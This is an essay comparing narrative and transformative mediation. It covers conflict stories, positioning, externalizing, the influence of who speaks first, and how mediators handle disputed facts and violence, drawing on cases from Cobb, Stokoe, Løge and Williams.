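# Narrative mediation compared with transformative mediation, and what the comparison shows about AI that retells a user's conflict

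## Two approaches to mediation that put relationships before settlement

In mediation, a third person, the mediator, helps people in conflict talk and negotiate but has no power to decide the dispute for them. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on settlements reached through mediation, makes the mediator's lack of authority to impose a solution central to its legal definition, whatever the process is called. Judges and arbitrators do have that authority. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties usually agree in advance to accept. A mediator does not even try to settle who is right or whose version is more accurate, as the New Zealand counselor and mediator John Winslade explains in his doctoral thesis (Winslade (2003), in *Discursive Positioning In Theory And Practice*). Parents have always done something similar with quarreling children, and managers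 with quarreling staff. The paid profession is only a few decades old, and its members now work on divorces, workplace complaints, tenancies, school suspensions and international agreements.

In the United States, *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* require mediators to follow the principle of self-determination, which means that the parties make the decisions. Textbooks commonly say, similarly, that the mediator runs the process and the parties shape the outcome. That division leaves out how the parties come to describe what happened between them, which falls between process and outcome. A mediator who spends two hours asking questions can hardly avoid influencing that description.

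For most of the profession's history, the standard method has been problem-solving mediation, in which the mediator looks for the interests behind the parties' positions and works toward a settlement. It goes back to *Getting to Yes* (1981), a book on negotiation by Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project. In their best-known example, two readers in a library quarrel over whether a window should be open or shut. Those are their positions, and a half-open window would satisfy neither. A librarian works out their interests, which are that one wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draft, and suggests opening a window in the next room. (The story comes from the management thinker Mary Parker Follett, whom Fisher and Ury thank in their acknowledgements, as Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett* points out. In her version she was one of the two readers, and there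 was no librarian.) The mediator gets the parties to define their problem in terms of interests and to think up options before judging any. If they get stuck, the mediator brings in an outside standard, such as a list of used-car prices. The mediator also helps them negotiate an agreement in which nobody loses.

Transformative and narrative mediation both developed in the 1990s in opposition to this model. Neither rules out solutions like opening the window next door. But the two readers were connected only by their disagreement over a draft, while people who see a mediator about a divorce or a dispute with a manager usually have a history together.

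### Transformative mediation

Robert A. Baruch Bush, a law professor, and Joseph Folger, a social scientist, had both worked in community mediation centers before they met. Folger and Bush (2014) recall in *Transformative Mediation* that when they compared cases in 1990, they both best remembered those in which people had come in "small and closed" and gone out "bigger and more open". They also worried that mediators were becoming directive, steering people toward outcomes much as a judge might. Their book *The Promise of Mediation* (1994) proposed transformative mediation as an alternative. In this approach, the mediator supports changes in how the parties interact and leaves the content and direction of the discussion to them.

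The theory starts from the claim that the worst part of conflict, for the people in it, is how it makes them behave (Bush and Folger, 2010, *Transformative Mediation*, a restatement drawn from the second edition of the book). People in a dispute lose confidence, get confused and can't decide what to do. They also turn inward, grow suspicious and stop taking in the other side's view. Weakness and hostility reinforce each other. The weaker one party feels, the more hostile that party becomes, the other responds in kind, and dealings that were once decent get steadily worse. Bush and Folger call this a crisis in human interaction, and they regard it as a normal response to conflict, not a defect in the people who have it.

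The model has two main terms for movement in the opposite direction. An *empowerment shift* is a party's move from confusion and weakness toward clarity and confidence. In the 1994 book, as Winslade summarizes it, this includes practical gains such as seeing more clearly what one wants or noticing that one has options. A *recognition shift* is a party's move from self-absorption toward openness to the other person. The party might see a past event a little more sympathetically, or even apologize for having thought the worst. Empowerment usually comes before recognition, because people who feel unsteady seldom reach out to an opponent. Both kinds of shift tend to involve relapses. Folger and Bush later said their first edition had failed to make the priority of empowerment clear. Some readers had concluded that a mediator should promote recognition even when this conflicted with a party's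 own choices.

Transformative mediation puts settlement second. Bush and Folger define mediation as a process that helps parties change their interaction from destructive to constructive while they discuss the issues. They expect people who have regained their clarity and can hear each other to find acceptable terms themselves, if such terms exist. Folger and Bush call it a persistent myth that the model devalues agreement. The mediator helps the parties look for an agreement if they want one, but does not introduce that aim. There is also some evidence that pushing for agreement backfires. Winslade reports research by Kenneth Kressel and colleagues in which more settlement-minded mediators were less successful at producing settlements, and their settlements were less durable.

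The US Postal Service adopted the transformative model for its workplace complaints in the 1990s. According to Winslade, it refused to judge the program by its settlement rate and looked instead at how many people took part and how many complaints were closed, including those that employees withdrew or dropped after mediation. *The Relational Mediation Approach Through the Lens of Intersubjectivity* (Dupuis, 2026) reports that about 90% of participants between 1998 and 2003 were satisfied with the process and with their mediator. That is impressive for a program that dealt with discrimination complaints, but it measures only satisfaction. Folger and Bush concede that confidentiality rules kept researchers from observing or recording the sessions, so the evidence for the shifts themselves is mostly what parties and mediators said afterwards.

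The theory overstates how certain it is that people want this from a mediator. Bush and Folger cite a study that asked people to describe conflict in metaphors, in which nearly all the negative metaphors expressed either powerlessness or alienation from the other person. This is decent evidence about how conflict feels, but weaker evidence about what people hope to get from mediation. Bush and Folger grant that parties rarely ask explicitly for a better interaction, and talk instead about closure and moving on. Bush and Folger also acknowledge that their explanation of why losing strength and connection hurts so much rests on a belief about human nature, which research cannot supply.

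### Narrative mediation

Narrative mediation came out of family therapy. In 1990 Michael White of Australia and David Epston of New Zealand published *Narrative Means to Therapeutic Ends*, the founding book of narrative therapy. They held that people understand their lives through stories, and they talked with families about a problem as separate from the person who had it, a technique called externalizing.

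Meanwhile, the conflict researcher Sara Cobb had begun to study mediation as a setting where people tell stories. Cobb and Rifkin (1991) examined how mediators talk, both in sessions and about their work, and described neutrality as something people produce in talk. With another colleague, they also noticed that whoever speaks first tends to set the terms of the discussion, so the second speaker has to work hard to avoid answering on those terms. In *Empowerment and Mediation*, Cobb (1993) examined party empowerment from a narrative perspective. Winslade and his longtime co-author Gerald Monk drew on that article in *How to Work with Conflict Stories* (Winslade and Monk, 2008) to argue that some accounts are more coherent or more rehearsed than others, and that this affects what becomes of them in mediation. Cobb later traced what happened to stories of violence across 30 community mediation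 sessions in *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*. This work helped explain what goes on in a session, but in Winslade's view it left rather unclear what a mediator should do about it.

Winslade came to that question as a school counselor who had grown impatient with hearing people complain about other people. He started offering to bring the two sides together, and mediated between teachers and principals, between families and school boards over suspensions, and between students after playground fights. In the mid-1990s he was one of about a dozen people who formed Waikato Mediation Services in Hamilton, New Zealand. He and Monk brought their interest in narrative therapy to the group, which tried the ideas out on disputes in organizations, neighborhoods and schools. The article *A Narrative Approach to the Practice of Mediation* (Winslade, Monk and Cotter, 1998) presented the resulting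 approach to other mediators as an application of White and Epston's work. Winslade and Monk's book *Narrative Mediation* followed in 2000.

In narrative mediation, the mediator helps the parties weaken the influence of a conflict story and build another account of their relationship. A conflict story is the account of events, characters and motives that a party uses to understand the dispute.

Winslade's main objection to Fisher and Ury concerns the idea of interests. The problem-solving model assumes that each person's own interests underlie a dispute. Winslade thinks that people learn much of what they want, and what they feel entitled to, from their culture. He had mediated disputes in which Maori parties were consciously arguing on behalf of Maori in general, and he notes that women in family mediations often take a stand against an assumption about marriage that affects other women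 too. A mediator who kept strictly to the problem-solving model would have to treat such a stand as only a position and look for a private interest behind it.

Narrative mediation started with far less research behind it than transformative mediation had from the Postal Service. In 2003 Winslade described it as still in its infancy and decided against a full outcome study because a negative result might hinder a promising practice before it had a proper chance to develop. That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but his thesis therefore rests on a close reading of two role-played mediations, in which the participants had no marriage or job at stake.

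### What "relational" means

Dupuis, a Canadian mediator, groups both approaches with two others as "relational" models. Dupuis says these models all assume that people care about both their own interests and their connection with others. Relational mediators work with each party's experience of the conflict and don't try to establish the facts behind it. They hope the parties will deal with each other differently afterwards, whatever they next disagree about.

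Folger and Bush distinguish a relational orientation to conflict from a relationship orientation. The word "relational" can wrongly suggest that the mediator wants to save the relationship. A couple can divorce in a relational way, with each person clear about what they want and able to take in what the other is saying. The parties also don't need a history together, since on the transformative view a quarrel between strangers causes the same weakness and self-absorption.

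The two approaches share a label but rest on rather different views of what people are like. Bush and Folger believe that people have inherent capacities for strength and for responsiveness to others, which conflict temporarily overwhelms and the parties can recover. Winslade and Monk avoid explanations that appeal to anyone's inner nature. They think people's feelings take shape within the stories they live in, that everyone lives in several stories at once, and that feelings will change when the story does. So a mediator does best to stay out of the way if the parties already have the strength in them, but if their feelings depend on the story they are in, working on that story starts to look like the most useful thing a mediator could do.

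### Two lists of hallmarks

In 1996 Folger and Bush published an article that listed ten hallmarks of transformative practice. The US Postal Service's *Hallmarks of Transformative Mediation* reproduces the list. According to the list, a mediator should leave responsibility for the outcome with the parties, not judge their views, be optimistic about their competence and motives, make room for strong feelings and uncertainty, and count small steps as success.

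Winslade and Monk read a 2001 version of the article, and it gave them the plan for the opening chapter of their second book. There Winslade and Monk declare "many sympathies" with what transformative mediators are trying to do, mention "some different emphases" of their own, and thank Folger and Bush for the cue. Then they answer with nine hallmarks of narrative mediation. The list opens with two assumptions that the mediator brings along, and the other seven items are practices. In plain words:

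1. Assume that people live through stories, which shape their lives as well as describing them.
2. Don't explain what people do by a fixed nature or personality.
3. Listen for the conflict story and, in the same words, for signs of another one (double listening).
4. Talk about the problem as a thing separate from the people it affects (externalizing).
5. Treat the problem story as something that holds the parties back.
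6. Notice what roles, rights and duties people's words give to themselves and to each other (positioning).
7. Find openings to an alternative story, one built from events that the conflict story leaves out.
8. Re-author the story of the relationship.
9. Keep a record of the progress.

Much of Folger and Bush's list calls for restraint or patience, while several of Winslade and Monk's items call for the mediator to help create a new way of talking about the problem and eventually a new story. Bush and Folger insist that a mediator may support a party's deliberation but must never replace it. They add that a mediator who tries to "get" people to shift takes control away from them and so impedes the shift he wants. Folger and Bush call the right stance "proactively following". Winslade asks how mediators can "invite disputing parties into meanings that make conflict resolution possible". Parties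 can decline such an invitation, but the mediator has still chosen which meanings to offer. The comparison therefore raises the question of how far a mediator may shape the account that the parties come to hold.

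## What it means to say that a conflict is a clash of stories

How much it matters that a mediator shapes the parties' accounts depends on what those accounts do. If two neighbors' stories are only reports on a quarrel that exists anyway, a mediator who changes the stories has changed very little. If the stories are the quarrel, the mediator has changed nearly everything. Writers on narrative mediation tend to slide between these views because they run together three claims:

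- People report conflicts as stories.
- Stories shape what people notice, feel and do.
- Nobody has access to a conflict apart from the stories about it.

Hardly anyone would dispute that people report conflicts as stories. *How to Work with Conflict Stories* points out that when a husband or wife asks "Why are you so late?", the answer is more likely to be a story than a list of reasons. A judge could agree and still try to work out whose story was true.

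A more ambitious claim is that stories shape people. Suppose a woman has decided that her brother-in-law looks down on her. She hears his remark about her old car as a dig and answers coldly, which gives him a reason to be cold back, so her account of the relationship has changed the relationship. In *Narrative Approaches to Understanding and Responding to Conflict*, Federman (2016) gives a larger-scale example, a small Brazilian town where people say that they would have nothing without sugar and that anyone who works in sugar is a hero. People there may resist a development project that brings in corn, mainly because of the story they tell about sugar.

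Federman also describes a stronger view, which she calls poststructural, that the narrative is "the locus of the conflict" and there is no quarrel behind the stories. Winslade and Monk come close to this when they write that stories "construct realities". But their complaint is about mediators who hear stories as camouflage and hurry past them to the facts, and someone who firmly believes in facts could share it.

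Narrative mediation depends on stories shaping people and on people having more than one story available to move to. It doesn't require that nothing exists apart from stories. "Construct realities" is a fair description of relationships, because two people who regard each other as enemies pretty much are enemies. It doesn't fit bank transfers, because two people can agree that no money changed hands and both be wrong.

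### Discourse and positioning

People draw on shared discourses when they make up their stories. Winslade and Monk take the word *discourse* from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and use it for a shared pattern of talk and practice that makes some assumptions seem natural. Some of their examples are harmless (it is polite to say thank you) and some are contentious (a man should be the head of the household). Another is "infidelity ends a marriage", which sounds like an observation but can work as an instruction. People hear it often and act on it, and each divorce that follows makes it look more like a law of nature. Winslade and Monk think this circularity makes alternatives hard to imagine.

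*Positioning* is the way an utterance gives the speaker and the listener roles, rights and duties. The idea comes from social psychology, and *Mediation with a Focus on Discursive Positioning* (Winslade, 2006) proposed it as a basis for mediation practice. A speaker takes up one position and, openly or not, invites the listener to take up another. Federman notes that positions tend to come in pairs; for example, nobody can be the teacher unless somebody else is the student.

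In *Narratives in the Wild*, the British psychologist Elizabeth Stokoe (2026) gives a good example from a recorded mediation. Three residents of a sheltered housing development, whom she calls Gary, Macy and Henry, had fallen out over flowers and bushes Macy had planted in the communal garden. An earlier agreement had held for about eight months. The mediator was still explaining how the session would work when Gary interrupted to say that he had had "a two hundred and fifty pound bike destroyed" by "either her or Henry".

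In that one sentence Gary presents himself as an injured owner with a right to complain and perhaps to get his money back. He presents Macy and Henry as suspects who owe an explanation, and as a team, since he doesn't know which of them did it and doesn't seem to think it matters much. He calls Macy "her" although she is in the room, so he is addressing the mediator rather than her, and he treats the mediator as a kind of judge. Henry rejects his role by replying that Gary must be joking, which Stokoe reads as a tacit denial and which also makes Gary look ridiculous. The mediator rejects his role too, telling them that they haven't started yet and returning to the ground rules. Stokoe thinks Gary brought up the bike to explain why the earlier agreement had failed, and that explanation also clears Gary of blame for the failure.

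Gary need not have planned any of this. The analysis is also no help at all in finding out who destroyed the bike.

### Noisy neighbors and controlling husbands

Winslade and Monk observe that disputants borrow characters and plots from familiar stories, such as those of the noisy neighbor, the controlling husband, the schoolyard bully and the punitive boss. Disputants find it much easier to fit themselves and their opponents into one of these stories than to invent a new plot. Winslade and Monk add that a familiar story also helps disputants win support from friends, relatives and even mediators.

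The support comes easily because the listener fills in much of the story. A woman who tells her sister that her husband is controlling needs only a detail or two, and her sister can supply the rest, including who deserves sympathy. If she says instead that he checks the bank account every night because his father went bankrupt, and that she has started hiding receipts, which makes him check more, she may be describing the conflict better, but her sister will ask questions before offering support. Federman, drawing on Cobb, says that conflict stories typically have oversimplified characters and plots that make the teller look legitimate and the opponent look illegitimate. But using a familiar character is no evidence against the teller, since some husbands are controlling.

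Stokoe's main material shows the effect of such characters in practice. She recorded several hundred telephone calls in which people first contacted a mediation service, usually about a neighbor. Mediators routinely asked what the caller had already done about the problem. Callers described failed attempts to talk, and often explained that the neighbor was the kind of person "you can't talk to". This justified asking for outside help, but it prepared callers badly for mediation, which consisted of talking. In one call, the mediator explained that the service helps both sides and doesn't decide who is right. After two and a half seconds of silence, the caller said she didn't think her neighbor would cooperate.

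Some mediators got around this. When another caller hesitated, the mediator remarked that *she* would be willing to see two mediators, wouldn't she, and the caller said "Oh of course" before the mediator had finished. Stokoe's explanation is that callers who describe their neighbor as the kind of person who won't take part imply that they themselves are the kind who will. The mediator had positioned the caller in a role from the caller's own story.

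This is good evidence that stories shape what people do, because the effect comes within seconds and is recorded. The effect is small, though, since the caller only agreed to an appointment, which is far from changing how she gets on with her neighbor. Stokoe calls the recordings a "naturally occurring experiment", but nobody assigned the mediators' wording at random, and friendlier callers may have drawn out better wording. Her work has still been influential. She has trained more than 4,000 mediators, and the UK Ministry of Justice took her advice on a campaign for family mediation. The ministry replaced "It's up to you to make things work" with "Mediators help you to make things work". The new line may well bring in more couples, but it also shifts some of the couple's part in the story to the mediator.

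Stokoe complains that most research on mediation relies on what people say afterwards or on simulations. People tell their story in an interview because a researcher has asked for it, but in a dispute they tell it to get something. Her criticism applies to the role-plays in Winslade's thesis.

### Who speaks first

If people tell stories to win support, the order in which the mediator hears them may matter a great deal. For *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) collected more than 30 sessions from community mediation programs in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the person who spoke second only denied or refuted what the first had said. Cobb and Rifkin concluded that, if their data were reliable, one of the speakers often could not establish any legitimacy of their own.

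A denial can be a weak reply because it leaves the accuser's terms in place. If a landlord opens by saying that the tenant wrecked the kitchen, and the tenant answers "I did not wreck the kitchen," the kitchen is still the subject and property damage is still the standard for judging the tenant. The tenant may have come to talk about a winter without hot water. By speaking first, the landlord has set the moral terms (who stands accused, of what, and by which rule), and the tenant must either answer on those terms or change the subject, which looks like evasion. Cobb and Rifkin's unusual use of the word "consensus" fits this case. They mean the shared language in which people frame a conflict, which people can have even while they disagree about everything else.

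The mechanism is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it. A denial by the second speaker doesn't show that the mediator believed the first. More seriously, the first speakers may mostly have been the accusers. In an opening that Cobb quotes from the same project, the mediator asks a Mrs. Green to begin because she brought the complaint, and courts had referred 26 of the 30 sessions in Cobb's analysis. If that order was usual, most of the second speakers were the accused, and accused people deny things whether they speak first or second. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to study sessions in which the accused went first.

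The denials did not prevent settlement, either. Cobb reports that 24 of her 30 sessions ended in an agreement. If these are the same 30 sessions, as they seem to be, at least 18 had both a flat denial and an agreement. But the second speaker may have signed an agreement written in the other side's terms, so settling needn't mean that things went well for them.

Stokoe's garden dispute follows the same pattern. Gary made his accusation before anyone's turn had begun, and the first thing Henry said about the bike was a denial. The mediator had just promised each person an uninterrupted turn, but the promise was not enough to keep the contest fair. Narrative mediators later used the finding about first stories to justify intervening in what the parties say. But disputants can see a mediator's help with one side's story as bias, as Garcia, Vise and Whitaker found in a small-claims case in *Disputing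 neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias*.

### Disputes about facts

Suppose Ann says she lent Ben $2,000, and Ben says she never gave him any money. One of them is wrong. If one of them is lying, a narrative mediator who treats both versions as stories, each with its own background and effects, takes the lie much more seriously than it deserves.

Mediators of every school decline to rule on facts, and *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial* lists "truth denial" among the less beautiful aspects of contemporary mediation in general. But a problem-solving mediator habitually looks for outside standards and would probably think of asking for Ann's bank statement. The narrative method allows a mediator to ask for it too, but the theory gives no particular reason to think of it, and a mediator who has learned to be wary of digging for facts may not.

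A better reply is that many disputes that look factual are only partly so. Suppose the bank statement shows that Ben received the $2,000, and he now says it was a gift. Whether it was a gift depends on what he and Ann said and understood at the time. Perhaps they are brother and sister, in a family where nobody uses the word "loan" but everyone who gets help is expected to give it later. The idea of discourse is useful here, because Ann and Ben may be relying on different assumptions about what family members owe each other without either of them noticing. Stokoe quotes a remark that describes this stage of the dispute well, that facts are "inert without narratives and worldviews to render them legible". The bank statement doesn't establish what Ben owes, though it does rule out every story in which he never got the money.

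The worst reply would be to claim that nobody has access to anything except stories. Even if people can know the past only through testimony and records, some testimony fits the records better than other testimony. The claim would also undermine the narrative mediator's own work. An alternative story can give weight to Ben's driving Ann to the hospital every week one winter only if he did drive her. A kindness that the mediator or Ben made up would deserve no weight, and if Ann believed it, she would have been deceived. Even Cobb and Rifkin, who argue that the ideas of neutrality and objectivity support each other, count cases and worry about whether their data are reliable.

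So the objection defeats the claim that there is nothing apart from stories, but the rest of the theory still holds, with one limit. When the parties can find the answer to a question of fact, they should do so before they reshape the relationship. If Ann handed over cash with no witnesses, a judge would have to decide the case on who bears the burden of proof, while a mediator could help the parties agree about the future without agreeing about the past. That might be the best available outcome, though it would still be unfair to whichever of them was telling the truth.

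### When a wrong becomes a need

Cobb raised a different worry in 1997, based on the 30 sessions at five community mediation centers in New England. She found stories of violence in 22 of them, and in 18 of those the talk shifted from rights toward needs, a change she calls domestication. For Cobb, a right connects the speaker to other people through a moral code that obliges them to act in certain ways, while a need connects someone's inner state to what other people do, without that code. Someone who says "You had no right to come into my house" is appealing to a rule that binds everyone. If they say "I need to feel safe at home" instead, they are describing themselves and making a request.

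In one case, a mother complained that a 15-year-old boy had broken into her house at midnight to see her daughter, whom she had forbidden him to see. She said that he had involved the girl in rituals such as drinking blood, and that neither his parents nor the school nor the police would listen. By the end of the session, the discussion was about the $32.34 cost of repairing a window screen, and the mediators never took up the rest of her story. In their defense, the dispute had already narrowed before it reached them, because the mother had brought a civil claim for the damage to the screen.

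What happened to a woman Cobb calls Mary is harder to defend. She and John, her daughter's father, were working out how to hand over the child, and Mary had a restraining order against him. In a private meeting, she told the mediators that one issue wasn't getting addressed. John had never exactly hit her, she said, but he had stabbed a kitchen knife into the counter in front of her face and smashed her things. The mediators offered to add something about "common respect," John's phrase, to the agreement. Mary objected that she had heard such generalities before. The mediators then settled on limiting what she and John would talk about, and advised her not to answer if he made a remark.

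Cobb defines a violence story broadly. Her definition, adapted from the literary scholar Elaine Scarry's work on torture, covers any account in which the speaker describes a weapon and a wound, a loss of voice and an attempt to make the pain stop. The "weapons" in these sessions included a pizza and some dirty laundry, so not all of the 18 cases were ignored assaults. But the domesticated stories also included rape, sexual abuse and beating, and Cobb found no relation between the severity of the violence and whether it was domesticated. She thought that training had probably improved since she taped the sessions in 1990. *Negotiating violence in family law mediation* (2021), which studied divorce cases, found that mediators often share a way of talking about partner violence, which suggests that how they handle it is still partly a professional habit.

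A narrative mediator can fairly answer that Cobb was studying ordinary community mediation, whose vocabulary of private needs is just what Winslade objects to in the problem-solving model. Someone listening for discourse might have noticed that Mary's complaint contained an assumption about what an angry man may do in front of the mother of his child, and asked about it. Cobb herself allows that the language of needs isn't always the problem. A woman's statement "I need for you to stop hitting me" can work as a claim of right if the others in the room take up the rule behind it. They did so in the four cases where the violence story survived. In one of these, a man who had assaulted a doctor had to apologize and pay the medical bills or face charges.

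That answers the charge about needs fairly well, but another item on Cobb's list is harder to answer. She found that mediators presented violence as a "difference" between the parties, so that the victim's account became "one possible reality" to compare with others. Narrative mediation seems more open to this criticism than problem-solving mediation, because it assumes there is always more than one story. A narrative mediator might listen to Mary, pick out the times when she and John had cooperated over their daughter, and build on those, while treating the knife much as the other mediators did.

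The mediator can avoid this only by treating some things as having happened. A mediator can consistently say that John stabbed the counter, that it was wrong, and that it isn't the whole history of these two people. But a mediator who declines on principle to decide what happened can't even say that John stabbed the counter. Declining to decide also doesn't keep mediators from forming a view. When Mary's two mediators were alone, one of them said "Maybe she's exaggerating". They had judged her credibility, and Mary had no chance to reply.

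A transformative mediator would have had less trouble with one part of this case. Mary raised the violence herself, and a mediator following her lead would have had no grounds for moving the conversation on to common respect. But if John had then denied everything, neither approach would have given the mediator a way to establish what happened, which is a court's job.

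## Externalizing: speaking of the problem as separate from the people

Mediators who leave the facts to a court still need a name for the dispute, and narrative mediators choose that name with unusual care. They externalize the problem, which means they speak of it as separate from the people it affects, so that those people can judge and oppose it.

Michael White began externalizing problems in the early 1980s, at first mostly with children. In *Externalising*, Carey and Russell (2002) explain that the therapist's basic move is to turn the client's adjective into a noun. A client says "I am a depressed person", and the therapist asks "How long has this depression been influencing you?" With a child who is always in trouble, the therapist may go further and ask how "Mr Mischief" manages to trick him. In *A Reflection on Externalizing*, an account of his early work with White in Calgary, Tomm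 (2025) describes the purpose as enhancing personal agency.

Narrative therapists often say that the person is not the problem; the problem is the problem. Findlay (2015), in *Naming problems as political action*, describes externalizing as "a position to work from, not a statement of truth". So a mediator can ask what distrust has done to two business partners without believing that distrust exists apart from them.

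Externalizing is easy to confuse with other things mediators do. Suppose two sisters run a bakery, and the younger one says, "My sister is a control freak. She checks every order I place." The mediator might reply in any of these ways:

- "She goes over each of your orders, and that bothers you."
- "You'd like her to trust your judgment."
- "When did this checking start, and what has it done to the two of you?"
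- "I don't think anybody is to blame here."

The first reply is a neutral paraphrase, which drops the insult and tries to keep everything else. The second reframes a complaint as a wish, as any problem-solving mediator might. The third is externalizing. It also changes the meaning, so it is a kind of reframing, but it makes the checking the subject and presents both sisters as people affected by it. The last reply denies blame, which externalizing doesn't require. A mediator can ask about the checking and leave open whether the older sister was wrong to do it, or whether the orders were a mess.

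Practitioners themselves blur this last difference. The Dulwich Centre, White's base in Adelaide, tells students in its *Statement of Position Map 1* that externalizing separates people from blame. Findlay first writes that it lets people blame the problem instead of the person, then makes the narrower claim that nobody need blame the person for *being* the problem. These claims are very different, because a man can stop thinking of himself as a brute and still be to blame for giving someone a black eye.

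### The statement of position map

White called his procedure for these conversations the "statement of position map" because it leads the client to take a position on the problem. He divides it into four stages in *Narrative Therapy with Children and their Families* (White and Morgan, 2006). The therapist and client first negotiate a definition of the problem close to the client's own experience, then map the problem's effects. Next, the client evaluates those effects, and finally justifies the evaluation. White says that real conversations seldom go straight from one stage to the next. Mediators also ask about the problem's history, usually before asking about its effects.

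*Conversations with divorced parents* (Løge, 2007) follows the whole sequence in a real dispute. Robert and Solveig, a Norwegian couple, had divorced nine and a half years earlier and had three sons, who lived mainly with Solveig. Robert worried about the boys' care and wanted to take it over. Løge, a family counselor, saw the parents separately at first because they couldn't talk freely in front of each other.

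The first step is to name the problem. Robert complained of Solveig's "mess and chaos". Løge asked how the mess and chaos had affected his thinking, and Robert brought up distrust, which became his name for the problem. After some negotiation, Solveig called hers "Suspicion".

The next step is to trace the problem's history. Robert said that Distrust had begun to influence him more than ten years earlier, which was before the divorce. A mediator with both parties in the room might also ask when things were worst and where they are heading. Winslade and Monk (2016), in *Mediação narrativa*, suggest asking people where they would be in six months or two years if they kept making things worse.

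The third step is to map the problem's effects on each party and on the relationship. Winslade and Monk would ask about sleep, friendships, work, family life and the bank account. They ask what the problem has been doing to the parties, and avoid asking what the parties have done to each other. Robert listed irritation, anger and a feeling of powerlessness. Solveig listed anxiety, self-blame, avoiding Robert and a sense that he was chasing her.

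Each parent then judged these effects. Robert thought they made him a less influential father and made it harder to work with Solveig. She said her anxiety and avoidance were isolating her and the boys from Robert.

Finally, Løge asked why they judged the effects as they did. Robert wanted Solveig's respect and didn't want his children to witness "all this nagging and hassling". Solveig said the boys had confidence in her and other people valued them, so she should think a little better of herself as a mother and stop feeling she had something to hide.

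The mediator chooses the questions and their order, but the party makes the judgment and gives the reasons for it. A mediator who skipped those two steps would be assuming that the party wanted to be rid of the problem, which is often only partly true. Carey and Russell describe a person who wants to be free of "worthlessness" but wants to keep the habit of thinking about how their actions affect others. The younger sister in the bakery might hate the checking and still be glad that it once caught a double order of butter. The party's reasons also show what the party wants, and narrative mediators use them as starting points for another story.

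White himself didn't always leave the judgment entirely to the client. After Richard, a frightened seven-year-old who hardly slept, had painted his fears, White asked, "Well, is that fair?" Richard said, "What?" White then asked whether it was fair that the fears took away his sleep, and Richard agreed that it was "really not fair". Richard made the judgment, but White supplied fairness as the standard. That is harmless with a boy who can't sleep, but disputes are often about what counts as fair.

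Løge's case also shows a drawback of externalizing. Robert arrived with a claim about how Solveig looked after the children, and by the end of the first step he had a name for something in his own mind instead. That was progress if he was wrong about the children's care, but if he was right, the conversation had moved off the subject. Løge checked separately that the children were not suffering abuse. She writes that she had no worry about their daily care after both parents had shown her photographs and talked about the boys with affection, but this is weak evidence of how the boys were looked after day to day. Robert replied, "I hope you don't forget the problems!" when Løge later proposed exploring the parents' skills and knowledge.

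### Two boys and a look

*Co-authoring New Relationships at School through Narrative Mediation* (Williams and Winslade, 2010) gives the fullest published example from a school. Michael Williams, a counselor at a New Zealand high school, mediated between two boys he calls Jerome and Jackson. Jerome had come around the corner of a school building with his friends and seen Jackson looking at him. His friends said Jackson wanted a fight. Jerome grabbed Jackson by the collar and asked if he did. Jackson said no, and a teacher separated them. Jackson explained that he had been squinting into the sun, trying to work out whether he knew Jerome.

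Williams began externalizing before either boy had told his story. He told them he had studied fights for years and would love to hear about this one. He guessed that "this fight just crept up on you" and asked whether that was right. By his account, both boys "nodded imperceptibly".

He then asked whether there had been "beef" between them for a while. There hadn't, since they hardly knew each other. The problem had almost no history, which made it much easier than most disputes that reach a mediator.

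When Jackson said that he wasn't allowed to fight because he was a boxer, Williams asked what had held him back apart from his club's rules. Jackson said that his parents would be angry, that he wanted to stay at school, and that his girlfriend had threatened to leave him if he fought there. Williams asked Jerome whether hearing this changed anything. Jerome said that it did, and that Jackson wouldn't fight back, "so it would be a boring fight".

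This was the first clear change, and it had little to do with externalizing. Jerome had learned a fact. He had thought that Jackson was lying about not wanting to fight, and now he had good reason to think otherwise. (He had also learned that Jackson had won all 21 of his boxing matches, 19 of them by knockout, which may have helped.)

Williams waited until then to ask about effects. Jerome had said he wanted to become an accountant, and Jackson an architect. Williams asked Jerome what would happen to his future if fighting sidetracked him. Jerome looked at the floor and said, "It wouldn't happen." Williams stretched out his hands as if reading the plaques on a building and announced, "Jerome, Accountant, and Jackson, Architect!" Both boys smiled. He never quite asked them to judge this effect or say why it mattered, because Jerome's sad answer had more or less covered both.

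Williams asked whether the boys could see that "pressure from others" sometimes pushes people to act against their own wishes. He wrote their reasons for not fighting on a whiteboard under the heading "Brilliant excuses to resist fighting" and suggested turning them into an agreement. Jackson wrote that they had sorted it out, Jerome added that it was all good now, and both signed. Then they apologized to each other unprompted. Jackson said, "I'm sorry I looked at you." Jerome said, "I am sorry too; I shouldn't let other people peer-pressure me." A year later they described themselves as good friends, and neither had disciplinary trouble on his school record.

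The result was good, and punishing the boys might well have produced a worse one. But we can't tell from this case whether externalizing caused it. Jackson already had several reasons not to fight, and because the boys barely knew each other, they might have calmed down after any friendly half hour with an adult who took them seriously. Williams and Winslade present the case as an illustration and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied this kind of work systematically.

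Jackson apologized first, though he had done nothing except squint. Williams was rightly startled. He had talked about the fight as something that crept up on both boys, which may have encouraged Jackson to think he owed half of the apology. In his own apology, Jerome used the word "pressure", which Williams had introduced a few minutes earlier, and didn't mention the collar.

### Who supplies the name

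It is unclear whose account Jerome was giving when he apologized. The idea that his friends were egging him on was his, but Williams supplied the noun for it. When Jerome said that he "just got angry", Williams asked how "guys like you manage their anger", which again turned Jerome's description into a noun and also extended the problem to Jackson, who had not said that he was angry.

Carey and Russell want the client to name the problem wherever possible. They assume that a phrase like "an anxiety disorder" probably came from somebody else, and they keep talking with the client until the client finds a better one, such as "the wobbles". This matters in practice because people tend to think an anxiety disorder is a matter for professionals, but they may have their own ideas about what to do with the wobbles. Carey and Russell also warn beginners against looking for the one right name as if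 it were a diagnosis.

This advice comes from therapy, where there is usually one client. In a dispute, the name that best fits one party's experience may accuse the other. If the younger sister calls the problem "the control" and the mediator adopts the name, the mediator has accepted her side of the argument before asking about the problem's effects. Carey and Russell say that a family of five can have five definitions of the problem and usually agree to work on one at a time. That works when everyone wants to help the same child, but two opponents will care whose word the mediator writes on the whiteboard, for the same reason that it matters who speaks first. Løge avoided this difficulty by letting each parent have a separate name for the problem, though "Distrust" and "Suspicion" are so close that she could probably have offered either word to both.

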